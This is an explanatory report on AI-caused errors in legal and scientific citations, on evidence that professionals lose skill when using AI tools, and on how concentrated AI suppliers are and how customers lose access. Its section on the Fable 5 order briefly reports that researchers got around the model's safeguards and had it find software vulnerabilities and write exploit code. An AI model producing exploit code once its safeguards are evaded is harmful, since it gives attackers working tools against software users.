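
Invented cases are the easiest errors to find, because a search shows that they don't exist. The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as invented citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings Faster Than Courts*. These shares cover only the errors people found. Misrepresentations are harder to find because, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out, a database search doesn't expose them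 and they may look right after a quick skim. A fall in invented citations could therefore leave the total number of errors unchanged. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation that the problem now often involves false quotes or statements of law.

The total number of documents is known for scientific publishing, unlike for the court records, so researchers can calculate how often errors occur. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues examined 500,000 papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. They checked 21.6 million references that carried a digital identifier against publication databases and flagged 1,135 as suspect. Two experts reviewed a random sample of 400 suspect references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. The share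 of papers with at least one suspect reference rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a wider audit of 111 million references and conservatively estimates that 146,932 were invented in 2025 alone. That suggests a rate many times higher than Topaz's, probably in part because invented references often have no digital identifier to check. Both audits measure only whether a source exists, so they would miss a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support.

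Invented references in scientific papers have increased despite evidence that newer models seldom produce them. UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references* describes a *Nature* report on an analysis, not yet peer reviewed, in which the latest models almost never invented references. Topaz suggests that the increase comes from wider use of AI, including older models. Journals also take months to publish a paper, so the figures for early 2026 partly reflect the models authors used in 2025.

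### Errors that professionals made before AI

Lawyers misquoted and miscited cases long before ChatGPT, and none of the examples above shows that they now make more mistakes overall. Worledge and colleagues found defective debt judgments that the Los Angeles court had approved without AI. On the Vals AI questions, unaided lawyers did worse than ChatGPT. That is the closest thing to a direct comparison of error rates in law, but it compares lawyers with a chatbot, while a client needs to know how lawyers who use a chatbot compare with lawyers who don't. A single score also doesn't distinguish an incomplete answer from an invented judgment, which can lead a court to fine the lawyer and stop trusting the client.

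The evidence does suggest, however, that AI has made invented references more common. Yin found that they rose sharply after language models came into wide use, especially in fields that adopted AI quickly and in manuscripts whose language suggested AI help. These are correlations, but the older kind of carelessness would not produce that pattern. Canadian court decisions that flagged fictitious citations also increased, from seven in 2024 to 80 in 2025, according to National Magazine. It counts 138 such decisions between January 2024 and April 2026, and courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of them.

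Greater vigilance may explain part of the rise in court cases. A commentary in Above the Law argues that before ChatGPT, judges seldom mentioned sanctions over a lawyer's miscitation and almost never imposed them. Some judges still hesitate to impose them. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a recent appeal in which a creditor's lawyer had used phantom quotations and false citations. The majority told him to take more care, while a dissenting judge wanted the kind of sanction the court had imposed for AI hallucinations. Because judges so rarely mentioned such errors in the past, there is no earlier count to compare with Charlotin's.

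## Loss of skill among people who use AI

A lawyer can catch a case invented by an AI tool with a quick search, but to notice that the tool's memo misreads a real case, she needs much of the knowledge she would use to write the memo herself. If using the tool erodes that knowledge, her checks will get worse even when she makes them carefully.

People use "loss of skill" for three different changes. In deskilling, a person loses an ability through disuse, like a partner who wrote research memos for twenty years and now struggles to write one. In never-skilling, a person fails to acquire an ability because a tool did the work through which people normally learn it. An associate who has edited hundreds of AI drafts but never written a memo may be in this position. Third, a firm can decide to give up a skill, as many did when they stopped teaching juniors to trace cases through printed indexes.

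Researchers have to measure the same people's unaided work before and after they start using a tool to show that they lost a skill (deskilling). Showing that people never acquired the skill (never-skilling) requires comparing those who learned with the tool to those who learned without it. A deliberate decision to give up a skill requires neither kind of evidence, but someone must first work out what the skill was for.

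### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation could undermine skill. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. This fine timing deteriorates without practice, so an expert who has spent months watching an automatic controller may perform like a beginner when she takes over. But she takes over only when something has gone wrong, and running the plant then requires more skill than usual.

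An operator's knowledge fades too. People recall most easily what they use often, and they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubts that classroom teaching can replace this experience. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an operator who must suddenly take over has no such preparation.

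The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. The first people to supervise an automated plant can draw on years of manual work that their successors won't have done.

Suppose a lawyer writes 50 memos a year, five of them on hard questions. If an AI tool takes over the 45 easy ones, she still has to answer the five hard ones, with a tenth of the practice. She has an advantage over the plant operator because she usually has days to respond and can look up the law. But she may be worse off in another way, because a general assistant will also attempt the hard memos, and she may let it. Bainbridge describes a plausible mechanism but cites few measurements, so other evidence is needed to establish whether professionals lose skill this way and how much.

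### An accounting firm that gave up its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a loss of skill at a northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. It draws on interviews with 13 people there, some of whom were interviewed several times. Part of the firm kept records of the buildings, vehicles and machinery that its clients owned. Such assets lose value each year, and the country's tax and accounting rules treat that loss in value differently, so accountants have to track the difference over many years. A small error can grow into a mismatch that is hard to trace.

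In 2008 the firm adopted a program that did this work. The accountants entered purchase prices and chose a method, and the program calculated the loss of value and produced a finished tax report. Errors had been frequent, but now the tax office rarely had questions. The program could display the logic behind its calculations, though the accountants seldom looked. "Surely you give up thinking about things for yourself," one said. The accountants sent off the reports without examining them, even though they were legally responsible for them.

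In 2015, managers replaced the program with a general accounting system to simplify the firm's software. The new system lacked the old one's functions. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the difference between the tax and accounting figures, because the accountants hadn't known that the old program did this for them. The firm had to call in consultants from the old program's maker to trace the errors.

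Both deskilling and never-skilling seem to have occurred. One accountant with 15 years at the firm and long experience of such assets said she was now unsure how to do the task. Two others had joined the unit around the time the program arrived and never learned the finer points. The managers did not intend this change, since they believed their accountants still had the skill. The head of the unit was surprised when an accountant could explain a figure only by saying it came from the program's report.

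These are recollections from one firm, and nobody measured the accountants' skill before the program arrived. The researchers found the problem by chance while studying automation more generally. Unlike a language model, the program followed fixed rules and made almost no mistakes. For seven years the firm got better reports for less work, and the lost skill did visible harm only after managers removed the program. Arguably, the managers' mistake was removing it without finding out what it did. Still, neither they nor the accountants noticed the loss while the program was running.

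### Colonoscopies before and after AI

Hospitals can measure this kind of loss more directly. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Patients whose doctors find adenomas in a larger share of examinations are less likely to develop cancer later, so hospitals use this share to measure quality. AI programs can now mark suspected growths on the screen while the doctor looks.

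Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced it with the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth of the original rate.

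If AI caused the fall, its overall effect on patients depends on the share of examinations done without it. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by five percentage points when doctors use it and lowers it by six when they don't. A hospital will then find adenomas in fewer patients overall if more than about 45% of examinations are done without AI.

Patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so the fall in detection could have other causes. Sánchez notes that detection may already have been falling, that it may vary with the season, or that the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other recorded factors, but patients can also differ in ways that weren't recorded.

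Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have searched less actively because they had got used to its prompts, without losing any ability to recognise an adenoma. An earlier experiment fits this explanation: it found that doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was marking growths. This habit might disappear soon after doctors stop using the tool.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), a Norwegian study, found no clear loss of skill. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Six had performed more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp (a growth that may or may not be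 an adenoma) measuring five millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The last phase did not differ significantly from the first in either group. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval corresponds to a rate of roughly 23% to 31% after AI. A fall as large as the Polish one would have taken their rate to about 22%, just below that range. The study therefore makes a drop that large unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is still possible.

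Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because of timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss might therefore be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have kept their skill because they never relied on the program. They found no more polyps with it than without it, and some endoscopists found its alert sound disturbing.

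The result for the less experienced doctors is even harder to interpret. Their first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, which Pedersen and colleagues discuss, also found that detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced AI, but the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss there too.

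### Learning a programming library with an assistant

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether an AI assistant stops people from gaining a new skill, whereas the experienced endoscopists already had theirs. The 52 participants were programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. All of them had instructions and could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write the complete, correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

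The programmers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%, according to the summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen was a fellow. The paper gives a smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). Those with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

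The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer needs to check an assistant's work. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors, typically three instead of one, and learned by fixing them. Many of these errors came from misunderstanding the ideas the quiz tested.

How people used the assistant was closely related to how much they learned. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the assistant's users into six groups.

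| What they did with the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or verify their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
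| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Programmers who asked the assistant only about concepts did about as well as those who had no assistant. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no noticeable difference, so thinking about the code probably matters more than spending time on it. But the groups were very small, and the programmers chose how to use the assistant. A programmer who already understands the subject better may ask better questions, and would score higher whatever she asked.

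The trial shows that people learned less in about an hour, but it doesn't show that they never acquire the skill. Someone who needs Trio for her job will use it again and may catch up. The participants also had little reason to study, since they received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as they could. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect newer tools that carry out whole tasks by themselves to reduce learning further, because users don't even have to think of questions, though they didn't test such tools.

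Trainees may sometimes learn more with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with AI to others trained conventionally, and reports that training with AI improved later colonoscopies. The study looked back at only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result. In Norway, the less experienced doctors kept no clear benefit after the AI was removed. Still, a trainee who sees a mark over a polyp she missed gets immediate feedback and does the rest of the examination herself, whereas a programmer who receives finished code may get no practice.

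### Giving up sooner when the assistant is gone

Much larger trials have tested what happens in the minutes after people lose an AI assistant. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online, of whom 1,058 were included in the analysis. In the first, participants solved 12 problems with fractions. About half had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that already had the answer to each problem. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. The second experiment repeated the first with a better design, and the third used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test.

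| | People analysed | Solved: had AI earlier | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI earlier | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the assistant could pass by copying its answers. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so more weak participants remained in the AI group. In the repeat, they decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipped problems could have been due to chance.

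In the repeat, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly asked it for answers. They later solved 65% of the problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as those who never had AI. Participants who had the assistant but said they didn't use it solved 89%, well above the 77% of the group that never had one, though neither group had any help. Those who didn't use it were probably more able or more motivated to begin with. The same may be true of those who asked only for hints, so their scores don't show that hints are harmless.

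A session of 10 to 15 minutes can't have erased arithmetic that adults learned at school. The people without AI had just practised on the earlier problems, while many of those with AI had copied answers, so part of the gap may come from missed practice. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers also make unaided work feel slower and harder, but they did not test this. The volunteers were paid a flat fee, so they had much weaker reasons to persist than a lawyer with a client waiting.

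### A bad first day or a lasting loss

Researchers can tell a temporary dip from a lasting loss only by testing people more than once after they stop using the tool. Suppose a hospital's doctors find adenomas in 28% of examinations before they get AI, 22% in their first week without it and 27% a month later. They have kept their skill but needed time to readjust. If the rate is still 22% after a month, they have lost some skill more lastingly.

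None of these studies reports both measurements. Liu and colleagues and Shen and Tamkin tested people within minutes of using AI. The Norwegian researchers pooled all the examinations each doctor did after they stopped using AI, so a poor start followed by a quick recovery could be missed. The Polish doctors still had the tool. The accountants' case comes closest to showing a lasting loss, since they had to relearn the task through long manual work, but nobody measured how far their skill had fallen.

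Liu and colleagues mention a randomised trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed lasting deficits in performance. Those students had learned less in the first place, so the trial doesn't show that people permanently lose skills they already had.

A hospital whose AI fails for two days needs doctors who can work well without it on the first day, so even a brief loss of skill could harm patients. A law firm whose tool is always available has less reason to worry about a brief loss. It has more reason to worry about whether its lawyers can still recognise a bad memo after five years of reading AI drafts. None of these trials followed working professionals for that long.

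### The calculator objection

Few people can still work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone misses the skill. Someone might argue that losing skill in legal research or routine programming would matter just as little. On this view, a skill is valuable for what it produces, so losing it does no harm if a tool produces the same thing better or more cheaply. People may even gain, because they can spend the time on something more useful. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues accept this for skills that technology has made obsolete, such as changing gears by hand.

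People can reasonably let calculators replace their own skill at arithmetic because calculators almost never make mistakes, are controlled by their owners, and work the same way every year. The AI tools that professionals rent have none of these advantages, so whether a skill is still worth keeping depends on whether people need it to check the tool, work during an outage or train their successors.

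Checking work usually takes only some of the skills needed to produce it. A lawyer checking a memo needs to know which issues it should cover, and she needs to be able to read a judgment and tell what the court decided. She probably doesn't need to remember how to format a citation. Shen and Tamkin similarly left code-writing questions out of their quiz, reasoning that AI or a web search easily corrects syntax mistakes.

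People may learn how to check work by doing the work they now hand over to AI. The programmers without AI seem to have become better at finding faults by making mistakes and fixing them. If lawyers learn to notice missing issues mainly by writing memos, a firm that hands over the writing can't keep that skill. The effect could be large. Suppose 2% of a firm's memos contain a serious error, and the share of these errors its lawyers catch (*d* in the checking rule) falls from 90% to 45%. The share of memos that leave the firm with a serious error then rises from 0.2% to 1.1%.

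Whether a firm needs people who can work without AI during an outage depends on how long the work can wait. A tax report due next month can wait two days, but a patient who has already prepared for a colonoscopy can't easily wait that long. Not everyone at the firm needs to keep the skill. If each expert independently has a 15% chance of leaving in a given year, a firm with three experts has a 0.3% chance of losing all of them that year, compared with 15% for a firm with only one.

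A firm that relies on one expert to preserve a skill may lose that person when it needs them most. One accounting firm had made a single employee responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching colleagues. That employee disliked the managers' decision to drop a program the staff relied on, and left soon afterwards, just when the others needed to learn how to work without it.

Training successors is the hardest of the three tests for the calculator objection to pass. Today's partners can check AI memos because they spent years writing their own. If they stop asking associates to write memos, the firm may not notice the loss of skill until those partners retire. Learners may also need skills that experts rarely use. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which students must understand before they can learn algebra, even though a calculator handles them easily.

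A firm can safely give up any skill it doesn't need for these purposes, and there will be many. It may need only a few people to keep others. But it has to check whether it needs a skill before its staff lose it. The accounting firm did not, and its managers learned from the tax office and their own clients what their staff could no longer do.

### Practice without the tool

Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impractical, practise on a simulator. She argued that a crude simulator is enough to teach how a process generally behaves, but only a realistic one can teach fast and accurate reactions. Because no simulator can include unforeseen faults, she also wanted trainers to teach general ways of solving problems instead of fixed responses. She did not test these proposals.

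The colonoscopy studies offer only indirect, mixed evidence on whether regular practice without AI preserves skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still performed an average of 34 examinations each without it in three months, yet their detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, that amount of unaided practice was not enough to prevent it. Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI did not decline over three years in which doctors did some of their examinations without it.

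Ordinary unaided work may lack feedback. A doctor who misses a polyp usually doesn't find out that day, so she can repeat the mistake in the next examination. She might learn more by searching a section of bowel alone, then switching on the AI to see what she had missed. A lawyer would get similar practice by listing the issues before opening a memo, so that she can catch omissions. None of the studies here tested whether either habit preserves skills.

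Practicing without AI also leads to worse or slower work when the tool is better than the learner. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found a polyp in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI and 39.5% while they used it. If that difference came from the AI, a trainee who did 100 examinations without it for practice would find polyps in about eight fewer patients. She could avoid this by practicing on recorded examinations or a simulator, or by taking an immediate second look with AI, though that would lengthen the procedure. A lawyer who practices without AI mainly loses time. If she writes one memo in 20 by herself, she gives up about 5% of the time the tool would have saved her.

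Organisations would need to enforce the practice. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, about 35% and then 25% of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway, even though the second group had received stricter instructions. Nobody tested what the accounting firm's staff had learned in training, and the firm only encouraged most of them to attend outside training. One accountant recalled often tuning out during the internal sessions because the software already handled what the trainer was explaining.

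Changing how the assistant responds may also help. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues describe, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version that guided students towards the answer reduced the harm but didn't remove it. Because the trial was randomised, it is better evidence than the comparison between people who chose to ask for hints and people who chose to ask for answers. Suppliers now offer similar settings, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode, but a junior lawyer with a deadline can switch to the ordinary version.

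These studies don't establish how much practice is enough, and the answer probably differs between tasks. A firm could find out by giving each lawyer a short research problem without AI every few months and having a colleague mark the answer without knowing who wrote it. To separate loss of skill from ordinary variation, the firm would need to run a first round before introducing the tool and use problems of similar difficulty each time. If the marks fell, it could increase practice without AI and see whether they recovered.

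## Few suppliers: concentration, switching and loss of access

A law firm whose staff still write some memos without AI can keep working when its AI tool stops working. How often that happens depends largely on companies further up the supply chain, some of which the firm never chose. Supplier concentration is the degree to which a market or a firm depends on a small number of suppliers. Figures for the whole market are a poor guide to a particular firm's exposure, because a firm can spread its work across every supplier in a concentrated market or depend entirely on one supplier in a market that has fifty.

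### Machines, models and products

The litigator's memo depends on three layers of companies: the owners of the computing centres, the supplier of the model and the maker of the product. In the 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, the top three cloud companies accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms named, the top three model providers for 44% of model providers, and the top three data providers for 33% of data providers. The model figure probably understates today's concentration, because most of the AI in the survey was of older kinds, which firms can buy from many small specialists.

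The two best-known market-share estimates for foundation models come from venture capital firms, and each firm ranks a company it has invested in first. Menlo Ventures, which owns a stake in Anthropic, estimates in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a stake in OpenAI, puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending at about 56% in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026).

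Both firms disclose their stakes, and the gap may reflect differences in their samples as well as bias. Menlo surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at American companies, and its estimate includes start-ups that build products on the models. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue and left out start-ups that make coding tools. Anthropic is especially strong in coding, where Menlo estimates its market share at 54%, so leaving out those start-ups lowers its overall share.

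Anthropic's share is much smaller in a third source. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for recording what models do, reports that OpenAI's models accounted for 55.3% of use among more than 20,000 organisations, Google's for 13.1% and Anthropic's for 7.3%. Langfuse counts use instead of money, and only among its own customers. None of the three sources drew a random sample. They differ on which company leads, but the same three companies have the largest shares in all of them. Their combined share is about 76% in Langfuse's figures and 88% in Menlo's.

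Products are more varied. Tully and colleagues count at least ten AI products with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and at least fifty with more than $100 million, and estimate that start-ups earn 63% of the revenue from AI applications. Among the large companies that Wang and colleagues surveyed, however, Microsoft leads in both office chat and coding, and 65% of the companies prefer an established supplier when one offers a suitable product. Many products also run on models from the same three companies, so there is less choice than the number of products suggests.

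### What the concentration index measures

Competition authorities summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage shares. A single company with the whole market scores 10,000, and ten companies of equal size score 1,000. Menlo's shares for 2025 give

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% of the market would add 144 if one company held all of it, but it adds less because Meta, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers share it. A market divided equally among three or four companies would have a similar total score.

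American authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its Herfindahl-Hirschman index is above 1,800. According to the National Law Review, under the 2023 Merger Guidelines they presume that a merger is illegal if it significantly increases concentration and either leaves the index above that level or gives the merged company more than 30% of the market. Quillian and Nabili (2025) note that the guidelines returned the concentration threshold to its lower, pre-2010 level. Both federal agencies have kept the guidelines since the change of administration, according to the law firm Vedder. If OpenAI and Google merged, they would have 48% of the market on Menlo's figures and raise the index by 1,134 points, twice the product of their shares.

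The other estimates also give scores well above 1,800. The table includes a forecast for 2026 from executives surveyed by Andreessen Horowitz, as reported by The Decoder.

| | Menlo, 2025 | Langfuse, September 2025 | Executives' forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 7.3% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 55.3% | 53% |
| Google | 21% | 13.1% | 18% |
| Index for these three | 2,770 | 3,283 | 3,457 |

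Regulators use the 1,800 threshold to judge mergers, which can leave customers with higher prices or less choice. A high score doesn't make a market illegal, and the threshold wasn't designed to measure the risk of losing access. If a hospital uses one supplier, an outage at that supplier stops the work that depends on it, whether the market has three suppliers or fifty.

Concentration matters more for how many organisations stop work at the same time. Dividing the index by 10,000 gives the chance that two randomly chosen dollars of spending went to the same supplier, about 28% on Menlo's figures. This is a rough guide to how often two randomly chosen firms would depend on the same company, and so might share its outages and possibly its mistakes.

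### Why firms stay with a supplier

Menlo Ventures (2025) asked 150 technical decision-makers in mid-2025 whether they had changed models in the previous 12 months. Only 11% had switched suppliers, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had changed nothing. Menlo describes switching as relatively easy but increasingly rare. Wang and colleagues think switching is becoming more costly. They also found that many OpenAI customers still used older models because those worked well enough.

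Prompts, the written instructions that tell a model how to handle a task, are the easiest thing for a firm to move to another supplier. Firms refine them by trial and error on one model. Tully and colleagues found that writing prompts is still the most common way to adapt a model, while retraining it on a firm's own data is rare. This makes switching easier, because a firm can copy its prompts into a rival model in an afternoon. But the rival may respond differently to the same wording, so the firm has to test whether the results are still good.

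Testing is likely to cost more than rewriting. The law firm in the earlier example needed nearly 1,100 checked memos before it could stop checking work where an error would cost $20,000. If the firm then switches models, that evidence no longer applies, and repeating the test would cost about $55,000 in lawyers' time, at $50 a memo. For work where a mistake costs only $500, the firm would need just 26 memos, costing $1,300. Switching is therefore most expensive for the firms that have tested most carefully.

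What a firm has built around a model also makes switching harder. *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off* (Popular AI, 2026) lists project rules, tools, tests, stored memory and automated workflows that may work only with one supplier on one platform. A hospital that has connected a model to its patient records must rebuild the connection when it switches and confirm that the new supplier may handle the data. Contracts may commit a firm to a set period or amount of spending. Staff also learn from experience which questions a tool handles badly, and much of that knowledge is useless with a different tool.

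Many firms may be satisfied with their supplier, so the low rate of switching doesn't prove that they are trapped. Menlo found that customers moved quickly between models from the same supplier. A month after Anthropic released Claude 4, the share of its customers using the new Sonnet 4 had reached 45%, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had fallen from 83% to 16%. Some of these customers must have tested the new model quickly or hardly at all, so retesting can't be the main obstacle to their changing supplier.

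European law makes it easier for customers to leave cloud companies. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026), customers have been able to switch on two months' notice since September 2025 and to move their data and applications within 30 days. From January 2027, the old provider can't charge for the move. Nobody has ruled on whether these rights cover access to a model. They also don't help a customer whose supplier decides to leave or has to withdraw a model on a government's orders.

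### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. At 5:21pm that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the American government to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version, inside or outside the United States. An American official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

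Anthropic disabled both versions for every customer the same day. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost access to a model that the order still allowed them to use. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working.

Most of what is public about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting them as weak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It later said that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports that several older or less capable models,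 including some from other companies, could do the same.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after it imposed them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic restored access for its direct customers the next day. Customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for Anthropic to restore it on those platforms.

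Anthropic had added a filter to the restored product. The filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, the user sees a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic announced the change, so users could know to retest, but a software company that had tested Fable in its first three days would still have had to repeat that work.

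The suspension probably did limited damage to professional work. Fable had been available for only three days, so few firms can have rebuilt important work around it, and users could go back to the models they had used the week before. An order against a model that thousands of products had used for a year would be far more disruptive.

Some firms may have been using Fable without having chosen it. A National Law Review guide to the order singled out software that automatically adopts a supplier's latest model, and advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and coding systems for connections to Fable. It also warned them to review a substitute before sending work to it, since promises to clients, data restrictions or regulators' rules might forbid the change. A bank could have needed several days to approve Opus 4.8, even if the model was available within minutes.

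The guide called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular advanced AI model. Foreign firms have more reason than American ones to worry about another such order. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, American staff at a New York law firm would have kept access to Fable, but British staff at a London firm would still have lost it. Also buying from OpenAI or Google would protect the London firm if an order applied to one supplier, but not if it applied to all advanced American models.

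### Three outages in one morning

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all reported problems within about 80 minutes of each other. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* gives the times. Anthropic confirmed errors affecting three of its models at 6:23am Pacific Time and reported a fix at 9:16am. OpenAI marked its problems with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex as resolved at 9:15am. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, reported a fix at 10:05am.

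Only part of the explanation is public. SpaceX, which owns xAI, said that an outage at its Memphis computing centre had affected Grok, and it apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic may have been one of them, because it had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre. However, ITPro found no confirmation that the Memphis outage caused Anthropic's errors. OpenAI blamed a routing error that began around 7:43am. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their cloud services that day, and Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, said its services were working normally.

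Some people on X suggested that users who lost access to Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. OpenAI's trouble started more than an hour after Anthropic's, which is consistent with that theory but also with coincidence, and a routing error can happen without a surge in users.

The confirmed facts show a weakness in the usual advice to keep a second supplier. Anthropic and xAI compete, yet Anthropic runs some of its models on computers that belong to xAI's owner. A firm that paid for Claude and kept Grok in reserve would have lost both that morning, whatever the cause. The firm could not have learned from its contracts how much risk the two suppliers shared, because suppliers rarely tell customers which data centre handles their requests. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that without a clear common cause, companies can't judge how likely such an event is to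 happen again.

For most professionals, the harm from an outage depends on when it happens. A litigator in California who loses her research tool from 6:23 to 9:16 in the morning may hardly notice. For a litigator in London, the same outage lasts from 2:23 to 5:16 in the afternoon, when she might be finishing a document due that day.

### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

A supplier can also end access deliberately. Cursor is a popular program for writing code that lets users choose among models from several companies. SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy it for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August. OpenAI announced on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it intended to stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It also said it would not give Cursor future models, including the forthcoming Astra.

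OpenAI's stated reason was distrust of the new owner. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now part of SpaceX. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let OpenAI cancel for a limited period after a change of ownership, and OpenAI says it gave the longest notice the contract provided for.

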